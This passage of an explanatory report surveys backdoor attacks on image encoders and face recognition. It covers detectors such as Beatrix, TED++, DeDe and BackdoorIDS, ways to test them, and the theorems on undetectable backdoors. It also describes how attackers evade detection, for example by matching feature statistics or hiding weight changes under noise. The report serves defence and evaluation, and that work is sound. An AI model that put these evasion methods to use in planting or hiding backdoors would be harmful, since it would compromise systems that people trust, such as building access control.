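| BadEncoder | Google's ImageNet encoder | 99.8% | 1% |
| BadEncoder | CLIP | 100% | 1% |

(The first four false alarm rates follow from the precision that Ma and colleagues report on test sets in which half the images carried triggers.)

The method worked less well on speech and text than on images. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it detected 77.5% of triggered speech recordings and between 75.2% and 89.8% of triggered texts.

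Beatrix caught almost all of BadEncoder's triggered inputs, even though Ma and colleagues applied it directly to the encoder's output, where BadEncoder matches the features. This seems to contradict the argument about late layers, but Beatrix probably succeeded because the match is loose. BadEncoder optimises only cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the feature vector, whereas the entries of a Gram matrix grow with that length. BadEncoder's triggered images also tend to form their own cluster.

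Ma and colleagues also tested an attack that matches the quantities Beatrix uses. It adds a loss that reduces the distance between the Gram matrices of triggered images and those of clean images from the target class. The CIFAR-10 results were as follows.

| Weight on the match | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.7% | 98.1% | 87.2% |
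| 0.1 | 91.8% | 96.2% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 85.1% | 14.0% |

Ma and colleagues stress that the model deteriorates badly at a weight of 1. But at 0.5, its accuracy is only about three points lower than at the lowest weight, and Beatrix misses nearly half of the triggered inputs. The same weight is much less useful to the attacker on traffic signs, where Beatrix still catches 93.6% of triggered inputs. A close match can therefore weaken this kind of detector considerably, but the effect depends on the task.

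The company should probably not run Beatrix only at the matching layer to detect a latent backdoor. For faces, that layer is fully connected and has a single number per channel, so Beatrix would calculate everything from the features that the attacker has matched. Beatrix also scores any value within the normal range as zero, so it can't flag an input for being too close to average. The convolutional layers before the matching layer look more promising.

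### Following an input from layer to layer

The company usually doesn't know the matching layer. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023), by Jebreel and colleagues, proposes looking for the layer that best separates poisoned from clean inputs. For a latent backdoor, this would probably be before the matching layer but late enough to distinguish between classes.

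Abbasi and colleagues note that checking whether an input's whole path through the layers fits its label can reveal poisoned examples that a nearest-neighbour test on a single layer misses.

Suppose employees A, B and T have two clean photographs each, and every layer produces a single number. A wears the trigger to pass as T, and the attacker has matched the features at layer 14. The last column gives the position of the first photograph of T when all six clean photographs are sorted by distance from the triggered input.

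| Layer | Photographs of A | Photographs of B | Photographs of T | A with the trigger | Nearest person | Rank of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 7, 8 | 1.4 | A | 5 |
| 12 | 1, 2 | 9, 10 | 5, 6 | 2.5 | A | 3 |
| 14 | 1, 2 | 9, 10 | 5, 6 | 5.4 | T | 1 |

At layer 14, the input looks like an ordinary photograph of T. But its ranks over the three layers are $(5, 3, 1)$, while a clean photograph of T might have $(1, 1, 1)$.

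TED (Topological Evolution Dynamics), a 2024 method, uses these ranks. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it and proposes an improved version. The defender needs access to the activations at each layer and some clean, labelled images. For each new input, TED finds the rank of the predicted class at every layer. It then reconstructs the input's sequence of ranks using principal component analysis, which learns the main ways clean sequences vary. A large reconstruction error suggests a trigger. If every clean sequence in the example were $(1, 1, 1)$, the reconstruction would also be $(1, 1, 1)$, and the triggered input's squared error would be $4^2 + 2^2 + 0^2 = 20$.

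Ranks can be misleading because they don't measure how far away the nearest image is. At layer 6, an input with the value 20 would have T as its nearest person and a rank of 1, even though the closest photograph is 12 away. Le and colleagues found this problem when they plotted the activations of a ResNet-18 with a backdoor. In an early layer, triggered and clean inputs were mixed together. In later layers, the triggered inputs moved away from the clean ones, although many still had an image of the target class as their nearest neighbour. By the last layer shown, the two groups had come together again.

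TED++ therefore adds a limit on distance. At each layer, it estimates how widely the clean images of a class spread and treats the region within that distance of them as a tube around the class. An input outside the tube of its predicted class gets the worst possible rank. If the limit in the example is 1, the triggered input is outside T's tube at layers 6 and 12. Its ranks become $(6, 6, 1)$, and its squared error rises from 20 to 50.

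Le and colleagues tested both methods against nine attacks on ResNet-18 models. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The averages over the nine attacks were as follows:

| Clean images per class | CIFAR-10, TED | CIFAR-10, TED++ | Traffic signs, TED | Traffic signs, TED++ |
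|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

TED++ did not always outperform TED. With five images per class on CIFAR-10, TED scored 0.992 and TED++ scored 0.921 against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the image. On TinyImageNet, TED++ averaged 0.892 over four attacks.

Two of the nine attacks, Ada-Patch and Ada-Blend, are designed to mix triggered and clean inputs in feature space, so they test the argument about layers. With five images per class on CIFAR-10, TED++ scored 0.996 and 0.931 against them, respectively. TED scored 0.864 and 0.623, so reading every layer doesn't guarantee detection. Le and colleagues report that most layers still separated triggered from clean inputs.

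AUROC is a poor guide to how many triggered inputs a detector catches at a particular false alarm rate, such as 1%. The company would have to measure that on its own model. It would need relatively little data, since five photographs of each of 65 employees is only 325 photographs. If the company lacked clean images for some classes, TED++ could use the most likely class that had them. With clean images missing for 40% of the classes, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.967 to 0.880.

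None of the nine attacks was a latent or encoder backdoor. A match at a late frozen layer should produce the kind of jump in the example, but a stranger has no correct class in any layer, so the ranks may be irregular even without a trigger. The company should also test the detector on photographs of strangers without triggers to see whether it responds to the trigger or just to an unfamiliar face, though it may be useful to flag both at a locked door.

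### DeDe: reconstructing the input from its features

*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) detects triggered inputs by comparing each input with a reconstruction made from its features. It uses a reconstruction because an encoder has no labels, and so no predicted class to compare the input with. If a backdoored encoder gives a picture of a cat the features of an aeroplane, a network that reconstructs the picture from those features should produce something unlike the cat.

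The defender trains this network, the decoder, on unlabelled images without changing the encoder. For each image, the decoder receives the encoder's features and a few small patches of the image, usually 10% of it, and learns to reproduce the whole. The patches help with colour and texture, which the features may not preserve. When checking a new input, the decoder normally sees only 1% of the image, so it has to rely more on the features. The score is the squared difference between the input $x$ and its reconstruction:

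$$\ell(x) = \lVert x - h(F(x), p(x)) \rVert^2$$

Here $F(x)$ is the encoder's features, $p(x)$ the visible patches and $h$ the reconstruction. The published method flags an input if its score exceeds 1.5 times the average error during training.

The training images can come from a different dataset than the encoder's, and up to 1% of them can contain triggers. In one test, training on 50,000 images took 71 minutes on a single graphics card.

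Hou and colleagues tested DeDe on BadEncoder and four other encoder attacks. In the main tests, half of the images carried triggers and, judging by the reported rates, DeDe flagged about half of the images in every case. A company wouldn't know in advance what share to flag. A second set of tests was more realistic, with triggers in only 1% of 10,000 images. Using a decoder trained on an unrelated collection, DeDe detected 96.5% of BadEncoder's triggered images and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the clean ones, which amounts to about 97 correct alarms and more than 800 false ones.

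In the same tests, DeDe detected 95.5% of DRUPE's triggered images, with 8.3% false alarms. It did almost as well against DRUPE as against BadEncoder, probably because it compares an image's features with the image itself. DRUPE makes the features of triggered images resemble clean ones, which should help it more against a detector that uses only features. The result supports the argument that triggered features are still inconsistent with the image when they closely match clean ones.

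DeDe also caught every triggered image from an attack that poisons CLIP's training data, with no false alarms. It was less accurate against CTRL, detecting 81.0% of triggered images with a false alarm rate of 19.3%. For that attack, Hou and colleagues changed how much of the image the decoder sees and added random noise to its training. A defender who didn't know which attack to expect might not make those changes.

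To use DeDe on a teacher with a latent backdoor, the company could treat the output of the last frozen layer as the encoder's features. From a triggered photo of the stranger at the door, the decoder should then reconstruct something closer to the office worker than to the stranger. But two faces in similar poses may differ much less, pixel by pixel, than a cat and an aeroplane, so detection rates on general images may not carry over to faces.

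### BackdoorIDS: covering the image piece by piece

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, March 2026) needs only the encoder and the input, without clean images, labels or training. It starts from the observation that a working trigger dominates an encoder's features, so covering other parts of the image hardly changes them. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the encoder responds to the rest of the image again and the features change abruptly. The features of a clean image change more gradually as it is covered.

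BackdoorIDS divides the image into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and covers them one at a time in random order. It stops after three quarters of the sequence, because even a clean image's features become erratic when little of it is left. The encoder produces features for every version. BackdoorIDS then measures the average cosine distance among the first five versions and multiplies it by a scaling factor to get a radius. It groups the features using DBSCAN, a clustering method that links points with enough neighbours within that radius. It classifies the input as clean if there is one cluster and as containing a trigger if there are more.

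Suppose the features of the first five versions of a triggered image are 0.001 apart on average and the scaling factor is 5, so the radius is 0.005. If the features jump by 0.4 when the trigger stops working, DBSCAN can't link the two sides of the gap. For a clean image, the features of the first versions might be 0.02 apart, which gives a radius of 0.1. Later versions that change in similar steps stay in the same cluster.

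Huang and colleagues tested the method with triggers in 5% of the images and ran DeDe on the same attacks. BadCLIP targets CLIP with an optimised trigger. BadVision targets the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, and spreads its trigger over the whole picture. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate.

| Attack | DeDe, original tests with 1% triggered | DeDe, tested by Huang and colleagues | BackdoorIDS |
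|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 96.5% / 8.2% | 89.0% / 18.5% | 95.8% / 17.4% |
| DRUPE | 95.5% / 8.3% | 69.9% / 20.9% | 82.8% / 19.2% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | Not reported | 70.2% / 25.3% | 93.1% / 28.4% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 88.0% / 19.3% | 55.1% / 28.0% | 95.8% / 25.8% |
| BadVision | Not reported | 7.0% / 29.7% | 97.0% / 23.8% |

DeDe did much worse in the second set of tests, even though both sets used decoders trained on STL-10, so a company can't assume it will reproduce the original figures. The user's tasks and the vision transformers differed between the two sets, so the comparison doesn't show which result is more typical. DeDe also rejected most clean images when Jin and colleagues tried it on Poison-then-Hide.

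BackdoorIDS catches most triggered images in these tests, but it also rejects between one in six and more than one in four clean ones. If each rejected clean image counts as an error, accuracy in the BadEncoder test falls from 79.1% to 65.7%. For the CLIP vision transformer, a coarser grid of 8 by 8 squares reduced false alarms from 25.8% to 6.7% but also reduced detection from 95.8% to 86.4%. The coarser grid may be better for a busy entrance.

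In the DRUPE test, BackdoorIDS missed 109 of the 632 triggered images. The trigger worked on only about half of the missed images, so about 8% of all triggered images both passed the check and produced the target class.

Choosing the scaling factor still requires some judgement, because a poor choice can increase either misses or false alarms. Huang and colleagues set it to 5 for small networks and 50 for large pretrained ones. Detection of BadCLIP on the vision transformer collapsed when images were JPEG-compressed at a quality setting below 40. Checking an image took about 0.03 seconds for the small encoders, 0.2 seconds for CLIP and 3.2 seconds for LLaVA.

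BackdoorIDS depends on how well the trigger works when partly covered, not on how closely the attacker matches the target's features. A latent backdoor's 4% square touches 16 of the 256 grid squares, so there is about a 23% chance that the first five versions of the image already cover part of it. If that small loss disables the trigger, the initial features will not be close together, and the method may miss the input. BadEncoder's white square touches 25 grid squares and evidently tolerates some loss, since the detection rate was 95.8%, but a computed pattern could be more fragile.

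### Blurring and other changes to the input

Yao and colleagues tried to exploit this possible fragility by applying a Gaussian filter, which blurs an image by mixing each pixel with its neighbours, to the inputs of the face student. They expected the blur to spoil the computed pattern because random patterns had worked badly as triggers. As the blur increased, the attack success rate fell faster than accuracy. But enough blur to bring the attack success rate below 20% also reduced clean accuracy from 91.8% to below 65%. They concluded that this loss of accuracy was too large for a practical defence.

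More recent methods try to remove the trigger and then restore the image with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. Huang and colleagues tested two of these methods, ZIP and SampDetox, which reduced BadEncoder's success rate from 99.5% to 15.9% and 11.4% respectively, but accuracy fell from 79.1% to about 63%. BadCLIP still succeeded about half the time on the vision transformer.

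A company could use an altered image to test for a trigger instead of passing it on as the final input. STRIP, an older detector, overlays an input with several random clean images and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer. The answer usually changes for an ordinary image but can stay the same when the input contains a strong trigger. In Ma and colleagues' tests, STRIP caught about 87% of inputs with fixed patches, but only 21% to 23% when each image had its own trigger.

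STRIP needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations, so a business that rents face recognition could use it if the provider returns those probabilities. But STRIP overlays another image on the input, which changes the trigger's pixels. If a latent backdoor's computed trigger is as sensitive as Yao and colleagues expected, it may stop working during the test, and the input would then look clean.

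## Testing a detector before relying on it

Detection rates reported in one paper often don't hold in another, so a company that wants to rely on a detector has to measure it on its own task. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting detection rates, false alarm rates and any delay the detector adds separately, and testing against attackers who know about the defence. A company can do the same in its own tests.

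### Building the test models

The tester needs models known for certain to be backdoored or clean, which means building them. A sensible way is to make pairs from one clean teacher. One copy gets a latent backdoor, and the other goes through the same retraining on the same images but without the matching objective. If there were no such control, a detector could score well just by detecting the retraining. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar control. Its attack adds random noise to the weights it changes, so the paper compares each backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise.

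The target should be a class that the released teacher doesn't include. The tester then runs the detector on the teacher, a student that includes the target, and a student that doesn't. If the detector needs a list of candidate classes, the tester should run it once with the target on the list and once without. A detector that succeeds only when the target is listed may still be useful, but it protects only the people the company thought to list.

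The matching layer and the number of frozen layers should also vary. For the 16-layer face network, the tester might match features at layers 14 and 15 and freeze 12, 13, 14 or 15 layers. Some of these students will have lost the backdoor during training and belong in a separate group, because a detector that passes them has not missed a working backdoor.

The tester should leave some types of attack out of the tuning entirely, because detectors easily overfit, as TrojAI found. For example, the tester could tune the detector on the original latent backdoor and BadEncoder, then score it on Poison-then-Hide and DSBA.

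A detector can do well on a small test by luck. CLIP-Inspector flagged all five compromised models that Jin and colleagues tested it on, but a detector that catches only 55% of such models would do the same about one time in twenty. A detector that raises no false alarms on ten clean models could still have a false alarm rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With no false alarms on 60 clean models, that limit falls to about 5%.

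### Counting only the successes that the trigger causes

Before scoring the detector, the tester has to confirm that each planted backdoor works. The usual attack success rate isn't enough to confirm this, because it also counts inputs that would have received the target label anyway.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 scans, half of which show a tumour, and the attacker's target is "no tumor". Without a trigger, the model gives that label to 480 of the 500 healthy scans and to 40 scans with tumours. A trigger that does nothing would therefore have a success rate of 52%, because 520 scans already get the target label. If the trigger hides another 46 tumours, the success rate rises only to 56.6%. The flip rate, which leaves out healthy scans and tumours the model already missed, rises from 0% to 10%.

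The flip rate is a share of all 500 scans with tumours. The model misses 40 of these even without the trigger, so the rate can't exceed 92%. To compare models of different accuracy, the tester could instead divide the number of flips by the other 460 scans, which gives 10%.

The correction can change how dangerous an attack looks. On tumour scans from a hospital that the victim hadn't trained on, Jin and colleagues measured a success rate of 48.7% for Hibernated Backdoor with the DINOv2 encoder, but a flip rate of 13.9%. Poison-then-Hide had a success rate of 71.5% and a flip rate of 40.5%. The correction matters less when few images belong to the target class. For aerial scenes with "parking lot" as the target, Poison-then-Hide on ResNet-50 had a success rate of 94.1% and a flip rate of 87.5%.

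A computed trigger may also fool a model that nobody has tampered with, and the flip rate doesn't correct for this. Choudhary and colleagues also tested their triggers on clean models. For a small convolutional network trained on house numbers, the trigger produced the target label 28.6% of the time on the clean model and 75.5% on the backdoored one. Only the difference, about 47 percentage points, is due to the altered weights. The tester should report the clean counterpart's rate next to the backdoored model's.

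The detector's own score needs a similar check, because some of the triggers it misses may have no effect, as BackdoorIDS showed. The detection rate is worth reporting twice, once for all triggered inputs and once for only those whose label the trigger changed.

### Why a low false alarm rate may not be low enough

Triggered inputs are likely to be rare in practice, which affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 carries a trigger and the detector catches 95% of triggered inputs. A million inputs then include 100 triggered ones, and the detector catches 95 of them.

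| False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. The same detector would look excellent on a test set in which half the inputs carry triggers, because 99% of its alarms would be correct. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, since the detector in the first row is right about 99.0% of the time, while one that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time.

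Whether a detector's false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how much work the alarms create. At an entrance with 1,000 visits a day, a 1% rate means about ten people a day have to show a badge. A company may accept that, provided the guards keep taking the alarms seriously. A service that checks millions of images a day probably couldn't review every alarm at that rate.

The detector with the higher AUROC can also be the worse choice. If detector A scores 90% of triggered inputs above every clean input and the other 10% below every clean input, its AUROC is 0.90. If detector B scores every triggered input above 97% of clean inputs but below the remaining 3%, its AUROC is 0.97. At a 1% false alarm rate, A catches 90% of triggered inputs and B catches none.

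The company should set the threshold on clean data from the task itself. For a door, that means pictures from its own camera, including pictures of strangers, people in hats and scenes in bad light. The company needs one set of pictures to choose the threshold and another to check it. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, the second set must contain about 3,000 pictures and produce no alarms. A hundred frames of one person walking past provide much less evidence than pictures from a hundred separate visits.

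A detector's default threshold can completely fail to separate backdoored models from clean ones. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, FeatureRE flagged every small convolutional network on two of the three tasks, whether clean or backdoored, and never flagged a ResNet-18 or a vision transformer.

For three detectors, the average gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate was 0.12, where 0 means no separation between backdoored and clean models and 1 means perfect separation. UNICORN did better than this average on vision transformers trained on traffic signs, flagging five of ten backdoored models and none of the ten clean ones, a gap of 0.50. But this was one of 27 comparisons, each with only ten pairs of models, so a gap of that size could be luck.

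The average also counts a gap in the detector's favour when it flags more clean networks than backdoored ones. On house numbers, Neural Cleanse flagged one of ten backdoored convolutional networks and three of ten clean ones, which was counted as a gap of 0.20 in its favour. If such gaps are counted as negative, Neural Cleanse's average over the nine settings drops from 0.14 to about −0.01, which is no better than guessing, and UNICORN's drops from 0.21 to 0.14.

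### The dispute over latent separability

A detector that assumes latent separability needs especially careful testing, because an attacker can work directly against that assumption. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) first confirmed the assumption for six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, where poisoned training images formed a group separate from clean images of the target class. They then built two attacks that also constrain the features, and ran four detectors on all eight attacks.

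| Detector | Poisoned images found, six existing attacks | Poisoned images found, two new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% and 10.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 0–100% | 0% and 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% and 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% and 0% |

SPECTRE, a 2021 method based on robust statistics, shows why the tester should hold out some types of attack. It would have looked nearly perfect if tested only on the six existing attacks, but the new attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time after SPECTRE cleaned the data and the researchers retrained the model. Activation Clustering also found nothing in two of the existing attacks, so a detector can fail even when the groups are separate.

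The new attacks became noticeably easier to detect when the number of poisoned images rose from 150 to 1,000. Qi and colleagues could still find a difference between poisoned and clean images by using the true labels, which a defender wouldn't have.

Qi and colleagues assume an attacker who can only poison data for a victim who trains a model from scratch. Someone who plants a latent backdoor controls the teacher model's training, which should make it easier to constrain the features. Qi and colleagues note that attackers with this control had already made poisoned and clean images indistinguishable in feature space.

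Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *DEFEAT* (2022), also assume an attacker who controls training and constrains the features. Their attack succeeded at least 98.7% of the time across three networks and three image collections. After Neural Attention Distillation, which repairs a model by training it to imitate a fine-tuned copy, DEFEAT still succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for five other attacks. The paper also tested STRIP, Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning, but none of these four defences looks for separate groups in feature space, so the paper is only indirect evidence about detectors that do.

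Defenders reply that a detector doesn't need triggered and clean inputs to separate at a single layer, because an input's path through the layers can be unusual even if its end point looks normal. The best evidence comes from Le and colleagues, who tested TED++ on Qi and colleagues' two attacks, Ada-Patch and Ada-Blend. TED++ still separated triggered inputs from clean ones well, although the original TED did much worse.

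*TED-LaST* (2025) notes that an attacker who combines several tricks can remove the separation between clean and triggered inputs, even in the neighbour rankings that TED uses. It therefore identifies the layers where these inputs differ most and gives those layers more weight. BARBIE also kept working when an attacker matched features to the target class.

Attackers can probably evade a detector that examines any single layer chosen in advance. Defenders make the narrower claim that some trace remains in another layer or in the relation between layers. That claim has held up in tests so far, but none of those tests used a latent backdoor. A company should therefore test the detector it plans to use against at least one attack trained specifically to evade it. It should run that attack at several strengths and record how much evasion reduces the attack's success rate and the model's clean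 accuracy.

### What the undetectability theorems prove

Tests cover only the attacks the tester thought to include. Some researchers have tried to establish the limits of detection in general by proving that no detector can find certain backdoors with a realistic amount of computing.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and gives the attacker's answer if it finds one. The paper proves that, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), nobody without the key can efficiently find a single input on which the altered and original models disagree, even with access to the weights. Trigger inversion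 therefore could not recover a working trigger. However, the construction doesn't hide the signature check itself, so someone who studied the weights might notice it.

The stronger result hides the backdoor even from an assessor who can read every weight, but it covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. That layer's weights are drawn at random, and training adjusts only the layer after it. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography, are hard to solve. A second version, for ReLU networks, instead assumes that sparse PCA is hard.

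Choudhary and colleagues extended the sparse PCA approach to ordinary pretrained image classifiers. Their attack changes the fully connected layers at the end of the network and hides the change under random noise. To detect it, an assessor would have to decide which of two distributions a set of vectors $y$ came from:

$$y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d) \qquad \text{or} \qquad y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d + \theta\, v v^{\mathsf{T}})$$

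In the first case, the vectors are pure noise, equally variable in all directions. In the second, they vary slightly more, by an amount $\theta$, along one unknown direction $v$, which involves only $k$ of the $d$ coordinates. With $d = 512$ and $k = 22$, there are about $10^{38}$ sets of coordinates that $v$ could involve. A method might avoid trying them all, so the belief that the problem is hard rests instead on a link to the planted clique problem, which asks whether a random network contains a hidden group of points that are all connected to one another.

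The theorem compares the backdoored model with the same clean model plus noise. According to the theorem, any efficient detector's advantage over guessing shrinks to zero as the layers get wider. It gives no rate, so it can't be used to predict how well a detector could do on a layer of a particular size.

A ResNet-18 trained on house numbers had an accuracy of 94.3%, with or without the noise, but the backdoored version averaged 85.2%. An accuracy test is efficient and would distinguish many of these backdoored models from their clean counterparts. It would be much less useful for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

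The proof also requires a detector never to flag a model that behaves like a clean one. A company that has the original publisher's checksum can be stricter and reject any altered file, even if it doesn't know whether the change was harmless noise or a backdoor.

None of these theorems covers backdoors that match the features of a class the model does not yet have. Choudhary and colleagues leave the feature encoder untouched and choose a target that already has a label. Replacing all the fully connected layers removes their backdoor, whereas a latent backdoor survives in the frozen layers. Matching a whole feature vector also requires different weight changes from hiding a weak signal in a few coordinates, so the proof would need new work to apply to latent backdoors.

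A latent backdoor may still be undetectable. Choudhary and colleagues cite a construction, which they consider impractical, that plants undetectable backdoors in arbitrary networks. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that two with the same behaviour look alike.

### Filtering inputs and removing a backdoor

Even if nobody can find a backdoor in the weights, a defender might still recognise a triggered input or make the backdoor harmless, since these problems have different limits.

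In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study input filtering as a game. The attacker picks a function $f$ with two possible outputs. An input $x^*$ is then drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker replaces $f$ with a function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

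A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the permitted functions can label in every possible way. The defender uses the model's outputs on random inputs to predict the correct output for the suspicious input, then checks whether the model's output matches.

Suppose $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000. With 999 random inputs, a suitable method mispredicts the answer for an ordinary input at most 1% of the time. The sample has at most about a 10% chance of including an input the attacker altered. Repeating the prediction with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes altered inputs unlikely to decide the outcome.

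Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no filter limited to realistic computing power works for all polynomial-size circuits, a class that includes practical neural networks. Efficient filters can still work for parts of that class. For polynomial-size decision trees with uniformly random inputs, for example, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once.

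The game also differs from a latent backdoor in that its trigger is random. Christiano and colleagues impose this rule because an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. Someone who plants a latent backdoor does compute the trigger, so the positive results give a company no guarantee against one. The negative result doesn't rule out a filter for latent backdoors either.

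*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for some kinds of task, backdoors can be removed without being detected. The method avoids running the suspect model on the suspicious input. Suppose a model should multiply its input by 3, but a backdoor makes it output 0 when the input is 7. The defender splits 7 into two random parts, such as 12 and −5, and runs the model on those instead. The outputs, 36 and −15, add up to the correct answer, 21. This works because the attacker can't have corrupted the model's outputs on most random inputs without ruining its accuracy.

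The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, such as a shallow decision tree. The defender doesn't need the model's weights. But the method doesn't apply to face recognition as it stands, because nobody can split a face into two random faces whose labels add up to the correct label.

Smoothing is easier to apply to images. The defender adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this can neutralise a backdoor if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues are more pessimistic, because an attacker who targets one input can also corrupt the model's answers for everything close to it. A visible sticker is a large change, and the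 noise needed to neutralise it would probably make the face hard to recognise.

Further training can remove a backdoor, but not reliably. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. Choudhary and colleagues' attack has no such protection, but fine-tuning the fully connected layers weakened it in some networks much more than in others. After 20 passes through a small clean dataset, the attack's success rate on house numbers fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18, but only from 75.5% to 71.1% for the small convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, a single pass raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, recovering most of what it had lost, but the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.
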